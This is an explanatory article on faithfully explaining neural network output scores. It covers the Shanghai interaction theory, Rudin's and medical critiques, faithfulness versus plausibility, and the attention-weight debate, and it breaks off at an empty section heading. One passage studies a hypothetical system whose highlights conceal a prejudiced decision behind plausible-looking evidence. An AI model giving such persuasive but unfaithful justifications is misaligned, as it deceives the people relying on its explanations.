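# Faithfully explaining a neural network's output score

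## Why is explaining a network's output score called the first challenge?

A deep neural network is a mathematical function made of many layers of simple arithmetic. A training algorithm sets its weights from examples, so nobody writes down the rules by which the network treats a new input. Explainable AI is the field that tries to recover such rules, or at least to give reasons for a particular output. One school of theory in this field, led by Quanshi Zhang at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, begins with the narrow task of faithfully explaining the single number that a network computes for an input, which it calls the first challenge. A faithful explanation accounts for the number by what the network does with the input, whether or not a reader would find that convincing.

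### One photograph, one number

Suppose a network that classifies animal photographs assigns one picture a probability of 0.9 for "dog" and divides the remaining 0.1 among the other classes. A theorist who wants to explain this result has to choose one number to explain, called the output score and written v(x), where x is the input. The Shanghai papers usually choose the log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probability for "dog" to the probability against it. Here that is ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2. A probability of 0.5 gives log-odds of zero, and a probability of 0.99 gives about 4.6.

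Explanations of this type need a single number because they work by subtraction. They compare the score with part of the picture present and with it absent, and treat the difference as that part's effect. Subtracting one list of a thousand probabilities from another would give a thousand differences instead of one. Chen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Defining and Extracting Generalizable Interaction Primitives from DNNs*, therefore suggest using the log-odds of the true class for networks with many outputs. Log-odds also suit addition better than probabilities do. A probability cannot pass 1, so further evidence hardly raises it when the network is already confident. Going from 0.9 to 0.99 adds only 0.09 to the probability but 2.4 to the log-odds.

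To refer to parts of an input, researchers divide it into input variables, each of which is kept or removed as a whole. These may be square patches of a photograph or words in a sentence. In *Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) picked ten patches at random from each image. A network has no input value that means "missing", so removing a patch means overwriting it with a baseline value, such as a flat grey or the average over the training images. A copy of the picture with some variables overwritten is called a masked input. With n variables there are 2^n masked inputs, counting the untouched picture, so ten patches give 1,024.

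The oldest kind of answer is an attribution, which gives each input variable a number for its share in the score. In an invented example, the variables are a dog's snout, its ears and the lawn behind it. The network's score is 2.2 for the whole picture and −1.0 when all three are masked. An attribution might credit the snout with 2.1 of the 3.2 difference, the ears with 0.9 and the lawn with 0.2. These shares hide any effect that parts have only together. In an example from Ren and colleagues, a dog's nose, tongue and cheek raise the score for "dog" as a group, and masking any one of them removes the increase. The school calls such an effect an interaction.

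All of this happens after training, on a network whose makers did not design it to be interpretable. The result is called a post-hoc explanation, and the dispute about the first challenge is over whether such explanations should be believed.

### The claim and the critics it answers

Zhou, Ren and colleagues (2025) write in *Towards the first principles of explaining DNNs*, an article its journal labels a "Personal View", that the "faithfulness of explaining the output score of a DNN is the first challenge", where DNN means deep neural network. In the sentence just before, they write more modestly of "one of the biggest challenges" in explainable AI. Other papers from the group also make more modest claims, and they differ on what needs to be explained. Chen and colleagues call summarising a network's knowledge faithfully in a few patterns "a core challenge". Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2025),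 in *Monitoring Primitive Interactions During the Training of DNNs*, call a faithful account of a network's decision-making logic "one of the fundamental objectives" of a theory. Knowledge and decision-making logic are both broader than a score, and the group's argument for getting from the score to them is open to question.

Explaining the score comes first because it is the foundation to get right before the more ambitious work begins. Zhou and colleagues do not present it as the most important result a theory could deliver. Later in their article, they say they expect the core evidence for their theory to come from explaining how a network changes during training, which they consider much harder than explaining a finished network.

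Zhou and colleagues introduce the claim as a response to what they describe as a long-lasting disappointment with post-hoc explanation, for which they name three sources. One is a 2018 finding by Adebayo and colleagues that some methods for highlighting the important pixels of an image give results that do not depend on the model. The other two are broader criticisms, one from a computer scientist and one from medicine.

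In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2019), Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues for using models that people can read from the start wherever a decision deeply affects someone's life. She reasons that a completely faithful explanation would equal the model, so the original model would be unnecessary. An explanation of a real black box must therefore be wrong somewhere. If it agrees with the black box 90% of the time, it is wrong 10% of the time, and a user who can't tell which cases it gets wrong has no good reason to trust it in any of them.

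Rudin's next objection is stronger because it applies even when the explanatory model's outputs match the original's. COMPAS is a proprietary score that American courts use to estimate whether a person will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple linear model to COMPAS, found that the fitted model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. Rudin points out that age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, so a model that uses race can match nearly all the outputs of one that never receives it, while giving the wrong reason for them. She argues that ProPublica's model could not establish that COMPAS depends on race, but she does not claim to know that it doesn't.

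For images, she discusses saliency maps, which highlight the regions a network relied on. In her example, the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute", made from the same photograph of a dog, look essentially the same. They show where the network found its evidence but not how it used that evidence. She adds that researchers tend to show such maps only for the correct class, so readers don't see the one for the flute.

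Rudin also offers evidence that interpretable models work. On data from Broward County in Florida, a list of three rules, found by a search algorithm called CORELS, had error rates similar to those of COMPAS, which draws on more than 130 factors. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. In a project on failures in New York City's electrical grid, she reports, different algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed data set, and the larger gains came from reading the models to find and correct faults in the data. She therefore proposes that nobody should deploy a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker version of this policy would only require organisations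 to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are.

This evidence comes from tables whose columns already mean something, such as age or number of arrests, and it is good for those cases. Rudin acknowledges this limit, and for computer vision she claims only that a model can include some forms of interpretability without losing accuracy. The networks that the Shanghai school studies mostly process images, text and point clouds, and a single pixel has no meaning comparable to that of a column for age.

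Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) make a narrower criticism, focused on health care, in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*. They argue that, for decisions about an individual patient, current methods are unlikely to fulfil three hopes people have for explanations: that they will win the trust of staff, show how the machine makes decisions and help to reduce bias. They support this with an overview of the techniques and a series of failure cases, which can show that the methods fail but not how often. Because their criticism is limited to current methods, a better method could in principle answer it, whereas Rudin's dilemma, if it holds, rules out every method.

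A related worry is now common in the medical literature. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* describes an "interpretability gap" in popular post-hoc methods, which rank the features that mattered for a prediction but don't explain why they mattered. Clinicians then supply the reason from their own knowledge and may too readily assume that the model relies on the features they would use, so even a correct attribution can mislead them.

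Zhou and colleagues take the disappointment as a reason to solve the problem. They propose writing the score as a sum of interactions that reproduces the network's output on every masked version of an input. This avoids Rudin's dilemma as she states it, because her argument concerns a substitute for the whole model over all possible inputs. An account of one photograph and its 1,024 masked copies can be exact on those copies without being equivalent to the network. It also could not replace the network, since computing it requires the network's scores. The proposal does not resolve her point about COMPAS, however. Ren and colleagues themselves concede that a close match between a network and a simpler stand-in "cannot fully guarantee" that both use the same inference patterns.

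### Why the score, and why before anything else?

Zhou and colleagues assert the ordering in a single sentence and do not derive it. Their papers, together with a talk by a frequent co-author, nevertheless contain the materials for an argument. It runs roughly as follows:

- Decisions rest on the score.
- Anyone who can run the network can measure the score exactly.
- For the explanation itself there is no ground truth, no answer key against which to mark it.
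- Whatever a theorist goes on to say about what the network has learned will inherit any error made in explaining the score.

If all this is right, it makes sense to start from the output score, the only quantity nobody disputes, and to build only on explanations that account for it.

**Decisions depend on the score.** In the simplest case, the score alone determines the decision, as when a program files photographs under "dog" whenever the log-odds exceed zero. Real decisions usually depend on other information too. Rudin points out that COMPAS does not account for the seriousness of the current charge. Judges have to combine the charge with the score, and some may not know that the score leaves it out. A faithful explanation of the score would at least reveal this omission, but it would explain only one input to the judge's decision.

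A further difficulty is that a network has more than one score to explain. Ren and colleagues list several acceptable choices for v(x): the log-odds of the true class, the raw score of that class before the network converts its raw scores into probabilities, or the loss, which is the penalty that training is meant to reduce. These choices can yield different explanations of the same prediction. If a patch's only effect is to lower the raw score for "wolf", an explanation of the raw score for "dog" gives the patch no credit, because that score is unchanged. But the patch raises the log-odds of "dog" by weakening a competing class, so an explanation of the log-odds must give it some credit.

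The habit of explaining the score of the *true* class causes another problem. When a network with many classes mistakes a dog for a wolf, the decision follows from the "wolf" score, so an explanation of the "dog" score concerns a number that nobody acted on. (With only two classes the problem disappears, since the log-odds of one are the negative of the other's.) Rudin's complaint about maps shown only for the correct label partly applies here too. The mathematics doesn't require the true class, so a user could choose the predicted one, but the premise holds only if the user has chosen the score that determined the decision.

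**Anyone can measure the score exactly.** This is the most secure of the four premises, and it explains much of the school's preference. One run of the network is enough to check a claim that masking the snout lowers the score from 2.2 to 0.4. It is harder to check whether the network has learned the concept of a snout. Chen and colleagues note that there is no accepted definition of a "concept" inside a network, because nobody can define mathematically what a concept is in human thought.

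Masking creates two problems. First, the number of runs doubles with every variable, so ten patches need 1,024 runs, twenty need more than a million, and thirty need more than a billion. Zhou and colleagues list this first among the limits of their theory. Second, the theorist wants to read the score on a masked picture as the score in the *absence* of the snout, but it is exact only for the picture with its grey squares. Those squares are also input, and the network may never have seen one in training. Zhou and colleagues say that a baseline should remove all the information in a variable without adding anything foreign to the training data, and they ask how to define such a state reliably. The group has published a method for learning baseline values, which they describe as an engineering approximation without a theoretical guarantee. Ren, Zheng and colleagues use averages over the training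 set, a common choice that eases the problem in practice. The measurement is exact once somebody has chosen a baseline, but that choice remains a matter of judgement.

**Explanations have no ground truth.** Huiqi Deng, an assistant professor at Xi'an Jiaotong University who has written several papers with the Shanghai group, opened a talk in April 2025 with this problem. In *Unified Explanation of DNN Inference Logic & Representation*, Deng (2025) said that faithfulness is hard to guarantee "because we do not have the ground truth of explanations". Her example, which resembles Rudin's husky and flute, is that popular methods may produce exactly the same explanation for the class "cat" as for the class "dog". There is no correct map to check either explanation against, so one can say only that two scores that differ so much should not share an explanation.

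The premise that explanations have no ground truth is too strong as a statement about explanations in general. The three rules from Broward County show the correct explanation for each prediction. If the model predicts an arrest for a 19-year-old man with no record, the reason is the rule about men aged 18 to 20. The ground truth is missing for trained networks that nobody can read, which are the ones that need explaining. Even these networks may have a firmer basis for explanation, since they perform a definite computation and every step can be inspected, but there is no agreed way to turn billions of multiplications into reasons.

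This premise also doesn't clearly help either side. If no answer key exists, the score is an attractive check, because an explanation that gets the score wrong must be wrong. But an explanation that gets the score right may still be wrong in other ways, and without a key nobody can say by how much. Chen and colleagues accept this for their own method, calling its match with the network's outputs a significant advantage but "still not the ultimate guarantee" of faithfulness.

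Within the school's own programme, errors in the earlier results clearly carry over to later claims, because the later claims build on those results. Zhou and colleagues reason that if a network's score is a sum of interactions, then the network's ability to generalise, or do well on new inputs, depends jointly on how well each interaction generalises. They treat the network's sensitivity to small malicious changes in the input the same way.

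An error in explaining the score can carry into later analysis. The group counts an interaction as salient, and keeps it for later analysis, if its effect exceeds 3% of the average gap between the scores on the full and fully masked inputs. If every picture behaved like the invented dog above, with a gap of 3.2, the threshold would be about 0.096. Now suppose that a different grey gives the fully masked picture a score of 0.2 instead of −1.0. The gap shrinks to 2.0 and the threshold to 0.06, and the effects themselves also change. This may change the list of salient interactions and every statistic computed from it, including those about how the network learned.

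The premise is less convincing outside the programme, where claims about problems such as over-fitting do not depend on an explanation of the score. Over-fitting is a network's tendency to memorise its training examples, and researchers usually detect it by the gap between the network's error on training data and its error on fresh data. They measured this gap long before anyone decomposed a score, and Zhou and colleagues use it to evaluate their own account.

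A complete explanation of a network's output score must reproduce that score, and this is unusually easy to check. It therefore makes sense to run this test early and reject any explanation that fails. This conclusion is a little weaker than the claim that the whole field should start by explaining the score, and some serious people would start elsewhere.

### Other places to begin

On Rudin's view, people have mostly created the problem of faithfully explaining a network's score by choosing to use black boxes. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) describes her proposal that anyone deploying a black box for decisions that deeply affect lives should have to prove that no interpretable model of similar accuracy exists. It predicts that if lawmakers adopted such a rule, black boxes would rarely or never be used for high-stakes decisions.

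There are two objections to using interpretable models. *Interpretable machine learning for genomics* argues that many real problems can't be solved with such models, and cites an argument that doctors must use whatever technology gives the best results on average, even if it is opaque. *No silver bullet* points out that "interpretable model" has no rigorous definition, and argues that these models need explaining too. The Broward County rules are an example. They predict no arrest for a 30-year-old woman with one prior offence, but no single rule gives the reason, because the prediction depends on all three rules failing to apply. It takes a little work to see that her age rules out two of them, her short record rules out the third, and her sex made no difference. This is easy with three rules, but with two hundred, somebody would have to compute the explanation and then check whether it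 was faithful, although for rules like these logic could settle that.

Other researchers would start with the parts inside the network. Ren, Zheng and colleagues cite Elhage and colleagues (2021), Meng and colleagues (2022) and Olsson and colleagues (2022), who study the internal components of language models. They distinguish that work from their own question, which is whether a network's essential logic is simple enough for any human-readable explanation to exist. The Shanghai school's own work offers a reason to start inside. Zhou and colleagues write that their sum of interactions is an equivalent account of the scores on masked inputs, but that this does not mean the network physically encodes such logic in particular neurons. Two networks could give the same scores on every masked input and still compute them differently. Someone who wants to repair a network, or predict how it will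 behave after part of it changes, has reason to care how it computes its scores.

In practice, the two starting points are closer than the word "first" suggests. When the input proved unwieldy, Ren, Zheng and colleagues moved inside the network. They took the values in a middle layer, reduced them to the ten directions along which they varied most, and treated those ten components as the variables to mask. This reduced the number of combinations to 2^10, and classification accuracy mostly stayed close to its old level (it fell from 0.98 to 0.97 on one image data set and from 0.95 to 0.90 on a data set about incomes). They were still explaining the output score. Researchers who claim that some internal part matters also use the output, since they normally test the claim by switching that part off and seeing what happens to the score. They do this at the end of the inquiry, whereas the Shanghai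 school starts with the score.

The remaining camp asks who needs the explanation and what for. *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular medicine* says that clinicians need it to anticipate how a model will behave, recognise how it is likely to fail and answer for decisions made under uncertainty. An exact decomposition of one score might contribute little to any of these. For example, Rudin reports that a network for reading X-rays had picked up on the word "portable", which appears on images from a certain type of machine and has no medical content. She concedes that even an ordinary post-hoc explanation would have revealed this. A rough map showing that the evidence came from a printed label would have been enough, even if its values added up poorly to the score.

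Users' needs differ, though, and some users need faithful explanations. *Interpretable Machine Learning* cites a survey by Bhatt and colleagues (2020) which found that organisations often use explanations for internal troubleshooting rather than showing them to the people affected. An engineer who troubleshoots with an unfaithful explanation will repair the wrong thing or, as Rudin puts it, have to troubleshoot two models instead of one. The law is a less helpful guide to what users need. Rudin finds it unclear whether the European Union's data protection rules would require an explanation of an automated decision to be accurate, complete or faithful.

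Some of the medical evidence also addresses a different question from the Shanghai school's. Harvard Medical School's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time* reports that heat maps over medical images located disease less well than human clinicians did. That is a sound reason not to rely on the maps at the bedside, but it does not show that they were unfaithful. A network may reach its score from the wrong part of the image, and a faithful map would then have to highlight that part.

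Putting this challenge first is one school's ordering, and the wider field has not adopted it. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, for instance, divides the methods used in oncology into post-hoc techniques, intrinsically interpretable designs and human-centred frameworks, which roughly correspond to the rival starting points. Ren and colleagues overstate the agreement when they describe earlier researchers as having "unanimously" reached a disappointing view of current explanation methods. *Beware explanations from AI in health care* cautions against requiring post-hoc explanations of medical devices, but Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, reviewed the criticisms and defended explainable AI against them. Critics and defenders alike treat the faithfulness of post-hoc explanations as not yet established, and Ren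 and colleagues write that how to formulate and guarantee faithfulness mathematically "is still an open problem".

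## What separates a faithful explanation from a plausible one?

Researchers disagree about how to define faithfulness mathematically, but most start from the same definition in words. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), an opinion piece on natural language processing, defines an explanation's faithfulness as how accurately it "reflects the true reasoning process of the model" and its plausibility as how convincing people find it. Both definitions come from earlier work. Jacovi and Goldberg objected that many researchers confused the two properties or tested one without saying which.

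A system that gives plausible but unfaithful explanations is easy to build. For example, a classifier can be paired with a second component that is trained on human-written explanations to write a sentence explaining each prediction. The component learns to write what a person would write, but nothing in its training ties the sentence to the classifier's computation. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who reads such an explanation beside a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes it as an account of how the model works. They think a convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst possible case in that setting.

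### One scan, four heat maps

An invented example shows how faithful and plausible explanations differ. A network scores chest scans for pneumonia. One hospital in its training data treats the sickest patients and stamps a small marker in the corner of every scan, so the network has learned to use the marker. Covering the marker lowers the output score from 3.0 to 0.3, while covering the lungs lowers it only to 2.8. Engineers then crop the markers out of the training scans and train a second network, which relies on cloudy areas in the lungs. A heat map for either network might not highlight what that network uses.

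| The network relies on | The heat map highlights | Faithful? | Plausible to a radiologist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| the marker | the lungs | no | yes |
| the marker | the marker | yes | no |
| the marker | the patient's shoulder | no | no |
| the lungs | the lungs | yes | yes |

The two heat maps of the lungs could be identical, so a radiologist couldn't tell which network either came from. Yet the same map would be faithful to one network and unfaithful to the other, because faithfulness depends on the map and the network, while plausibility depends on the map and the reader. No radiologist would like the map of the marker, but it is the one that would stop another hospital from buying the first network.

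For this reason, Jacovi and Goldberg want human approval kept out of any test of faithfulness. They argue that people who understood the network well enough to recognise a correct explanation would not need one, and that for the same reason nobody can write a set of correct explanations to test against. This is slightly overstated, because people can check an explanation by experiment, as the engineers did when they covered the marker, even though they can't check it just by looking at it.

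Jacovi and Goldberg also reject judging an explanation's faithfulness by whether it helps people do their work. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when its prediction is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would trust the predictions with sensible-looking highlights, distrust the others and make better decisions, even though the highlights would not reflect how the system made any of its predictions.

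### How people measure plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg's follow-up, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), describes two usual measurements. Researchers either compute how much the highlighted parts of an input overlap with the parts human annotators marked as evidence, or ask people what they think of the explanation. For images, a common overlap score is the Pointing Game. Annotators draw a box around the object, and the score is the share of images in which the pixel with the highest attribution falls inside the box.

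Such a calculation uses only the map and the human markings, so a map that ignores the network can still score well. Wang and Wang (2022), in *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics*, give the example of an edge detector, a program that traces the outlines in a picture. It would do well in the Pointing Game whatever network it was supposed to explain.

A low value is no more informative, because either a bad explanation or a strange network can produce it. Wang and Wang show this with a linear model that recognises handwritten digits. In a linear model, each pixel adds its weight times its brightness to the score, so a map of these products is faithful. They changed the weight of the top left pixel equally for all ten digits until that pixel had the largest attribution. This raised all ten scores by the same amount, so the predictions didn't change and accuracy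 stayed at 79.51%. The Pointing Game score fell from 100% to 0%, though the map was faithful to the raw scores both before and after the change.

Their example does depend on explaining raw scores. Adding the same amount to every class's score cancels out in the log-odds, so an explanation of the log-odds would give the corner pixel no credit. In another experiment, which does not have this weakness, they took an untrained image network, VGG-16 with random weights, and altered photographs imperceptibly until it classified 99.956% of them correctly. Heat maps for this network look worse than those for a trained one, but they may still be accurate, because a network with random weights has not learned what an object looks like.

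### What existing tests take for granted

If human judgement can't be used to test faithfulness, the test needs another basis. Jacovi and Goldberg found three assumptions behind the tests in use. They present these as the field's working assumptions and do not endorse all of them.

The model assumption is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. A method then fails if it gives different explanations for two models that make the same predictions. An explanation that can itself make predictions, such as a decision tree fitted to a network, fails to the extent that its predictions differ from the network's. Models that predict differently must reason differently, but the assumption also requires models with the same predictions to reason the same way, which conflicts with Rudin's point about COMPAS that models can match in their outputs and differ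 in their reasons.

The prediction assumption is that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. Kindermans and colleagues applied it by adding a constant to the inputs and checking whether the explanation changed while the decision did not. This assumption can also fail. Suppose a network responds to either the marker or a cloudy lung. Two scans of the same patient, one with the marker and a nearly clear lung and the other with no marker and a slightly cloudier lung, could look much alike and get the same score for different reasons.

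The linearity assumption is that some parts of an input matter more than others and that each part contributes independently. It justifies erasure tests, in which a researcher deletes the words with the highest attributions and expects the decision to change, or deletes those with the lowest and expects it to stay the same. The dog's nose, tongue and cheek from the previous section violate this assumption because they raise the score only when they appear together. The Shanghai school in effect abandons the assumption by using interactions.

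Since none of these assumptions holds everywhere, a critic can always find a case where a given method fails, and Jacovi and Goldberg observe that researchers had made a habit of doing so. They consider this unproductive. An explanation simpler than the model loses information, so it must be wrong for some inputs, and they call a strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn". They call instead for measuring degrees of faithfulness, whether for particular models and tasks, for neighbourhoods of similar inputs or for a single input.

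Rudin starts from a similar premise and concludes that users should not trust the explanation at all. Jacovi and Goldberg's answer works only if someone can find out where an explanation is accurate, and they leave it to the field to develop a method for doing so.

### The dispute over attention weights

The best-known argument about whether a plausible explanation was also faithful concerns attention. A network with attention turns each word of a text into a vector, a list of numbers, and gives each word a positive weight, with the weights adding up to one. It then computes its prediction from the weighted average of the vectors. In a hostile film review, the largest weight may fall on "waste", which looks like a reason for the prediction. Many researchers presented such weights as explanations.

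Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested the practice of using attention weights to explain predictions on text classification, question answering and inference between pairs of sentences. Their main networks used a BiLSTM, which reads the text in both directions, so each word's vector also carries information about the words around it. They reasoned that faithful weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and that changing the weights should change the prediction.

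Jain and Wallace ranked the words of each text by attention and by gradient, which measures how strongly the prediction responds to a small change in a word. They compared the rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. It averaged 0.37 on film reviews and only about 0.1 on newsgroup posts about hockey and baseball. Rankings made by deleting each word in turn agreed with attention about as poorly. When they replaced the BiLSTM with a component that processes each word separately, τ on the film reviews rose to about 0.65. A likely cause of the disagreement is that a BiLSTM mixes information from neighbouring words into each word's representation, so a weight on "waste" is partly a weight on its neighbours.

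They then changed the weights directly. Shuffling them among the words often had little effect on the prediction. For each text, they also searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that moved the prediction by no more than 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). For one review, the original weights favoured "waste" and the substitutes favoured "was", but the network's output was 0.01 both times. Hospital notes of patients with diabetes were an exception. A few words are enough to identify diabetes in those notes, and moving the weights off them did change the prediction.

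Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the results on agreement but criticized the search for alternative attention weights. Jain and Wallace had detached the weights from the component that computes them and had chosen a new set for every text. For an average film review of 179 words, the search could adjust 179 weights while holding a single output score steady, so its success was unsurprising. Nor did it show that any working network would produce such weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention can be *an* explanation without being the only one.

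They ran four tests on the two-class tasks. In one, they made all the attention weights equal. This lowered the F1 score (where 1 is perfect) on one set of news stories only from 0.964 to 0.960. Attention hardly mattered on either news data set, so they dropped both. In another test, they retrained the model from eight random starting points to see how much attention weights vary anyway. For patients without diabetes, the weights varied so much that Jain and Wallace's substitute weights looked less remarkable.

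In the first of the two more important tests, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a complete rival network to match the original's predictions on all texts while keeping its attention weights far from the original's. On film reviews, one such rival reached an F1 of 0.905, against 0.902 for the original, with an average distance between the weights of 0.615 out of a maximum of about 0.69. So working networks with very different weights do exist, although for most data sets Jain and Wallace's search had exaggerated how easily the weights can change without affecting the predictions. In the second test, Wiegreffe and Pinter used the weights in a simple network that processes each word in isolation. On the film reviews, it scored 0.905 with the original attention weights, 0.888 with weights it learned for itself and 0.700 with the rival's. On notes about anaemia, though, the rival's weights worked as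 well as the original's.

Neither result settles whether attention is faithful. The simple network shows that the original weights pick out words that are useful for the task, but Wiegreffe and Pinter themselves describe this kind of importance as independent of the model, whereas faithfulness is about one particular model. The rival network is evidence against attention's faithfulness only if one accepts the model assumption. If the rival reaches the same predictions in a different way, a faithful method *should* explain it differently. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that the answer depends on whether one wants a plausible explanation or a faithful one, and that anyone who treats attention as the one true explanation should be more cautious because of the rival networks.

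Later work has only partly settled the question. According to *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods* (2022), Serrano and Smith set the highest attention weight to zero and found that the prediction often stayed the same. By contrast, *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that an attempt to train Wiegreffe and Pinter's rival models for question answering and sentence inference failed to produce different weights. How much the weights can vary seems to depend on the task.

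Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, judged that neither side had definitive theoretical support, and mathematically analyzed a network with a single layer of attention. In such a network, each word's contribution to the score is its attention weight multiplied by a second number, which the network also computes from the word and which may be negative. Suppose that in a film review "popular" has a weight of 0.7 and a second number of 0.1, while "questionable" has 0.2 and −2. "Popular" then adds 0.07 to the score and "questionable" subtracts 0.4, yet a map of the weights ranks "popular" first and can't show that any word counted against the film. Lopardo and colleagues conclude that post-hoc methods capture more than the weights do, though their proof covers only one layer of attention and large language models have many.

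*A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (Rizzo, Veneri and colleagues, 2022) divides an explanation into evidence taken from the model and the interpretation people give it. This distinction clears up part of the dispute over attention weights. The weights are flawless as evidence because the network computes with them, but the interpretation that a heavily weighted word is an important one may be unfaithful.

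### Do the two aims conflict?

In the scan example, faithfulness and plausibility conflict only because the network uses the marker. Wang and Wang make the general point that a faithful explanation looks plausible when the network works as people expect and implausible otherwise. Whether the two aims conflict therefore depends largely on the network.

In *Does Faithfulness Conflict with Plausibility?*, Lu and Ma (2024) tested six attribution methods on two networks, BERT and RoBERTa, which were judging sentiment, detecting what a user wants and labelling topics. They measured plausibility by comparing each method's ranking of the words with a ranking by GPT-4, a language model used in place of a human expert. They measured faithfulness by blanking out words and recording how the prediction changed. Two methods did well on both measures: the Shapley value, which averages a word's effect over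 all the orders in which the words could be added, and LIME, which fits a simple model to the network's behaviour around one input.

The evidence for plausibility is thin. Lu and Ma checked GPT-4's word rankings against a single researcher's, on fewer than 90 texts for each network and task, and the two agreed well (rank correlations of 0.71 to 0.86). But the methods' full rankings correlated only weakly with GPT-4's. The Shapley value and LIME did better on the top words, sharing over 60% of their top four with GPT-4 in two of the tasks. The texts in those tasks averaged between seven and nine words, so two random choices of four words would share about half.

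GPT-4 saw the text and the label but not the network, yet on topic labelling its own word rankings did better in the tests of faithfulness than those of the gradient and attention methods. In one test on BERT, which measures how much probability the predicted class loses when the top-ranked words are removed, the Shapley value scored 0.89, GPT-4 0.58 and raw attention 0.44. Evidently these networks rely largely on the words that a person would pick. Lu and Ma showed that faithfulness and plausibility can coincide where the network behaves sensibly, but their result does not address the case of the marker.

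In a follow-up paper, Jacovi and Goldberg argue that pursuing plausibility as a goal is an ethical problem. People explain things for several reasons, including to teach, to assign blame and to persuade. Someone who receives an explanation from a machine wants to understand the decision, not to be persuaded that it was right. A system optimised for plausibility serves persuasion anyway, and when its prediction is wrong, it justifies the error convincingly. Jacovi and Goldberg compare this to the difference between an innocent mistake and a lie. Since a network has no intentions, the fault would lie with whoever chose to optimise for plausibility.

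Their main example is a system in two parts. A selector highlights some words, and a predictor makes the decision from those words alone. Researchers had accepted the highlights as faithful because the predictor provably used nothing else. But suppose the selector has learned to associate "Iran" with negative reviews, and its training also rewards highlights that resemble human ones. Given a review that calls a film about the history of Iran interesting and says the reviewer was disappointed only that it was so short, the selector can reach a negative verdict because of "Iran" but highlight "disappointed", which leads the predictor to the same verdict. The highlight then makes the error look like an honest misreading and conceals the prejudice behind it.

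The example is hypothetical, but Jacovi and Goldberg found signs that highlights carry hidden information. On film reviews, a separate program that was given only the positions of the highlighted words correctly guessed one such system's decision 69% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. They note that this doesn't prove the predictor used the positions.

Jacovi and Goldberg trace the trouble to what social scientists call social attribution, people's habit of reading intentions into behaviour. A user who sees a highlight assumes that somebody chose it as a summary or as evidence. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore require an explanation to describe the model's steps truly, and they also require those steps to do what users will naturally assume they do. They propose that the predictor first decide on the full text, and that the selector then find words from which the predictor reaches the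 same decision. This removes the selector's influence over the decision. The selector might still leave out "Iran", since the predictor could reach the same decision from "disappointed". Jacovi and Goldberg promise only that the highlighted words support the decision, so a user who takes them for all of the evidence would still be misled.

A faithful explanation can be easy to understand even when it is unwelcome. For example, a radiologist can fully understand a heat map that highlights the marker and still be appalled by it.

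### What people mean by "faithful"

Part of the disagreement comes from the word itself, which researchers use for at least three relations between an explanation and a network.

The least demanding standard of faithfulness is that the explanation gives the same output as the network. Suppose the marker and diseased lungs always occur together in the archive. A surrogate model that reads only the lungs could then match the marker network's score on every scan there, and it would be faithful in this sense. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), which deals with language models' explanations of their own answers, uses a slightly stronger standard, that an explanation should help an observer predict the model's behaviour on related inputs.

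A stricter standard requires the explanation to match the network's output even when the input is altered. Covering the marker makes the network's score collapse but leaves the surrogate's unchanged, so the surrogate fails. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines faithfulness relative to a chosen family of interventions and a tolerance. The attributions must predict the effects of those interventions to within the tolerance, and the network's training must have covered inputs altered in that way. Placing grey squares over a photograph would fail the second condition for any network whose training data didn't include such images.

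Even within this meaning, some criteria for faithfulness can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, rewrote eight published criteria in a common form. The criteria differ in which altered inputs they compare, which score changes they count in an explanation's favour and how they combine the results. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the general idea of faithfulness leaves these choices open, because highlighting words can mean either that the prediction depends on them or that they are enough to produce it. The choice of criterion has to depend on what the explanation is for. American lenders, for example, must tell rejected applicants the principal reasons for the decision, and official guidance requires these to be factors the lender actually considered.

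In the most demanding sense, an explanation is faithful only if it describes the internal process the network actually uses. One network might detect the marker and simply add to the score, while another might use it to infer which hospital took the scan and then apply that hospital's rate of pneumonia. The two could give the same score on every masked scan, but only the second identifies the hospital. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), which is about sentences that describe a network's internal states, calls an explanation faithful in this sense if the role it ascribes to a state is the role the state plays in producing the output. The criteria that Shanklin and colleagues compare can't test for this, because they are based only on scores. The Shanghai school's criterion, a match on masked inputs, can't test for it either, since it covers faithfulness under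 only one family of interventions.

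## How can faithfulness be tested when the true reasoning is unknown?

Nobody has a correct explanation of a trained network to compare a new one with, so researchers test explanations by experiment. They may scramble the network and see whether the explanation changes, or remove the parts of the input that the explanation ranks highest and see whether the output score falls. Some retrain the network after the removal, and others build a network whose reasoning they know in advance. Each experiment catches some bad explanations but misses others, and a few also reject good ones.

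### Scrambling the network

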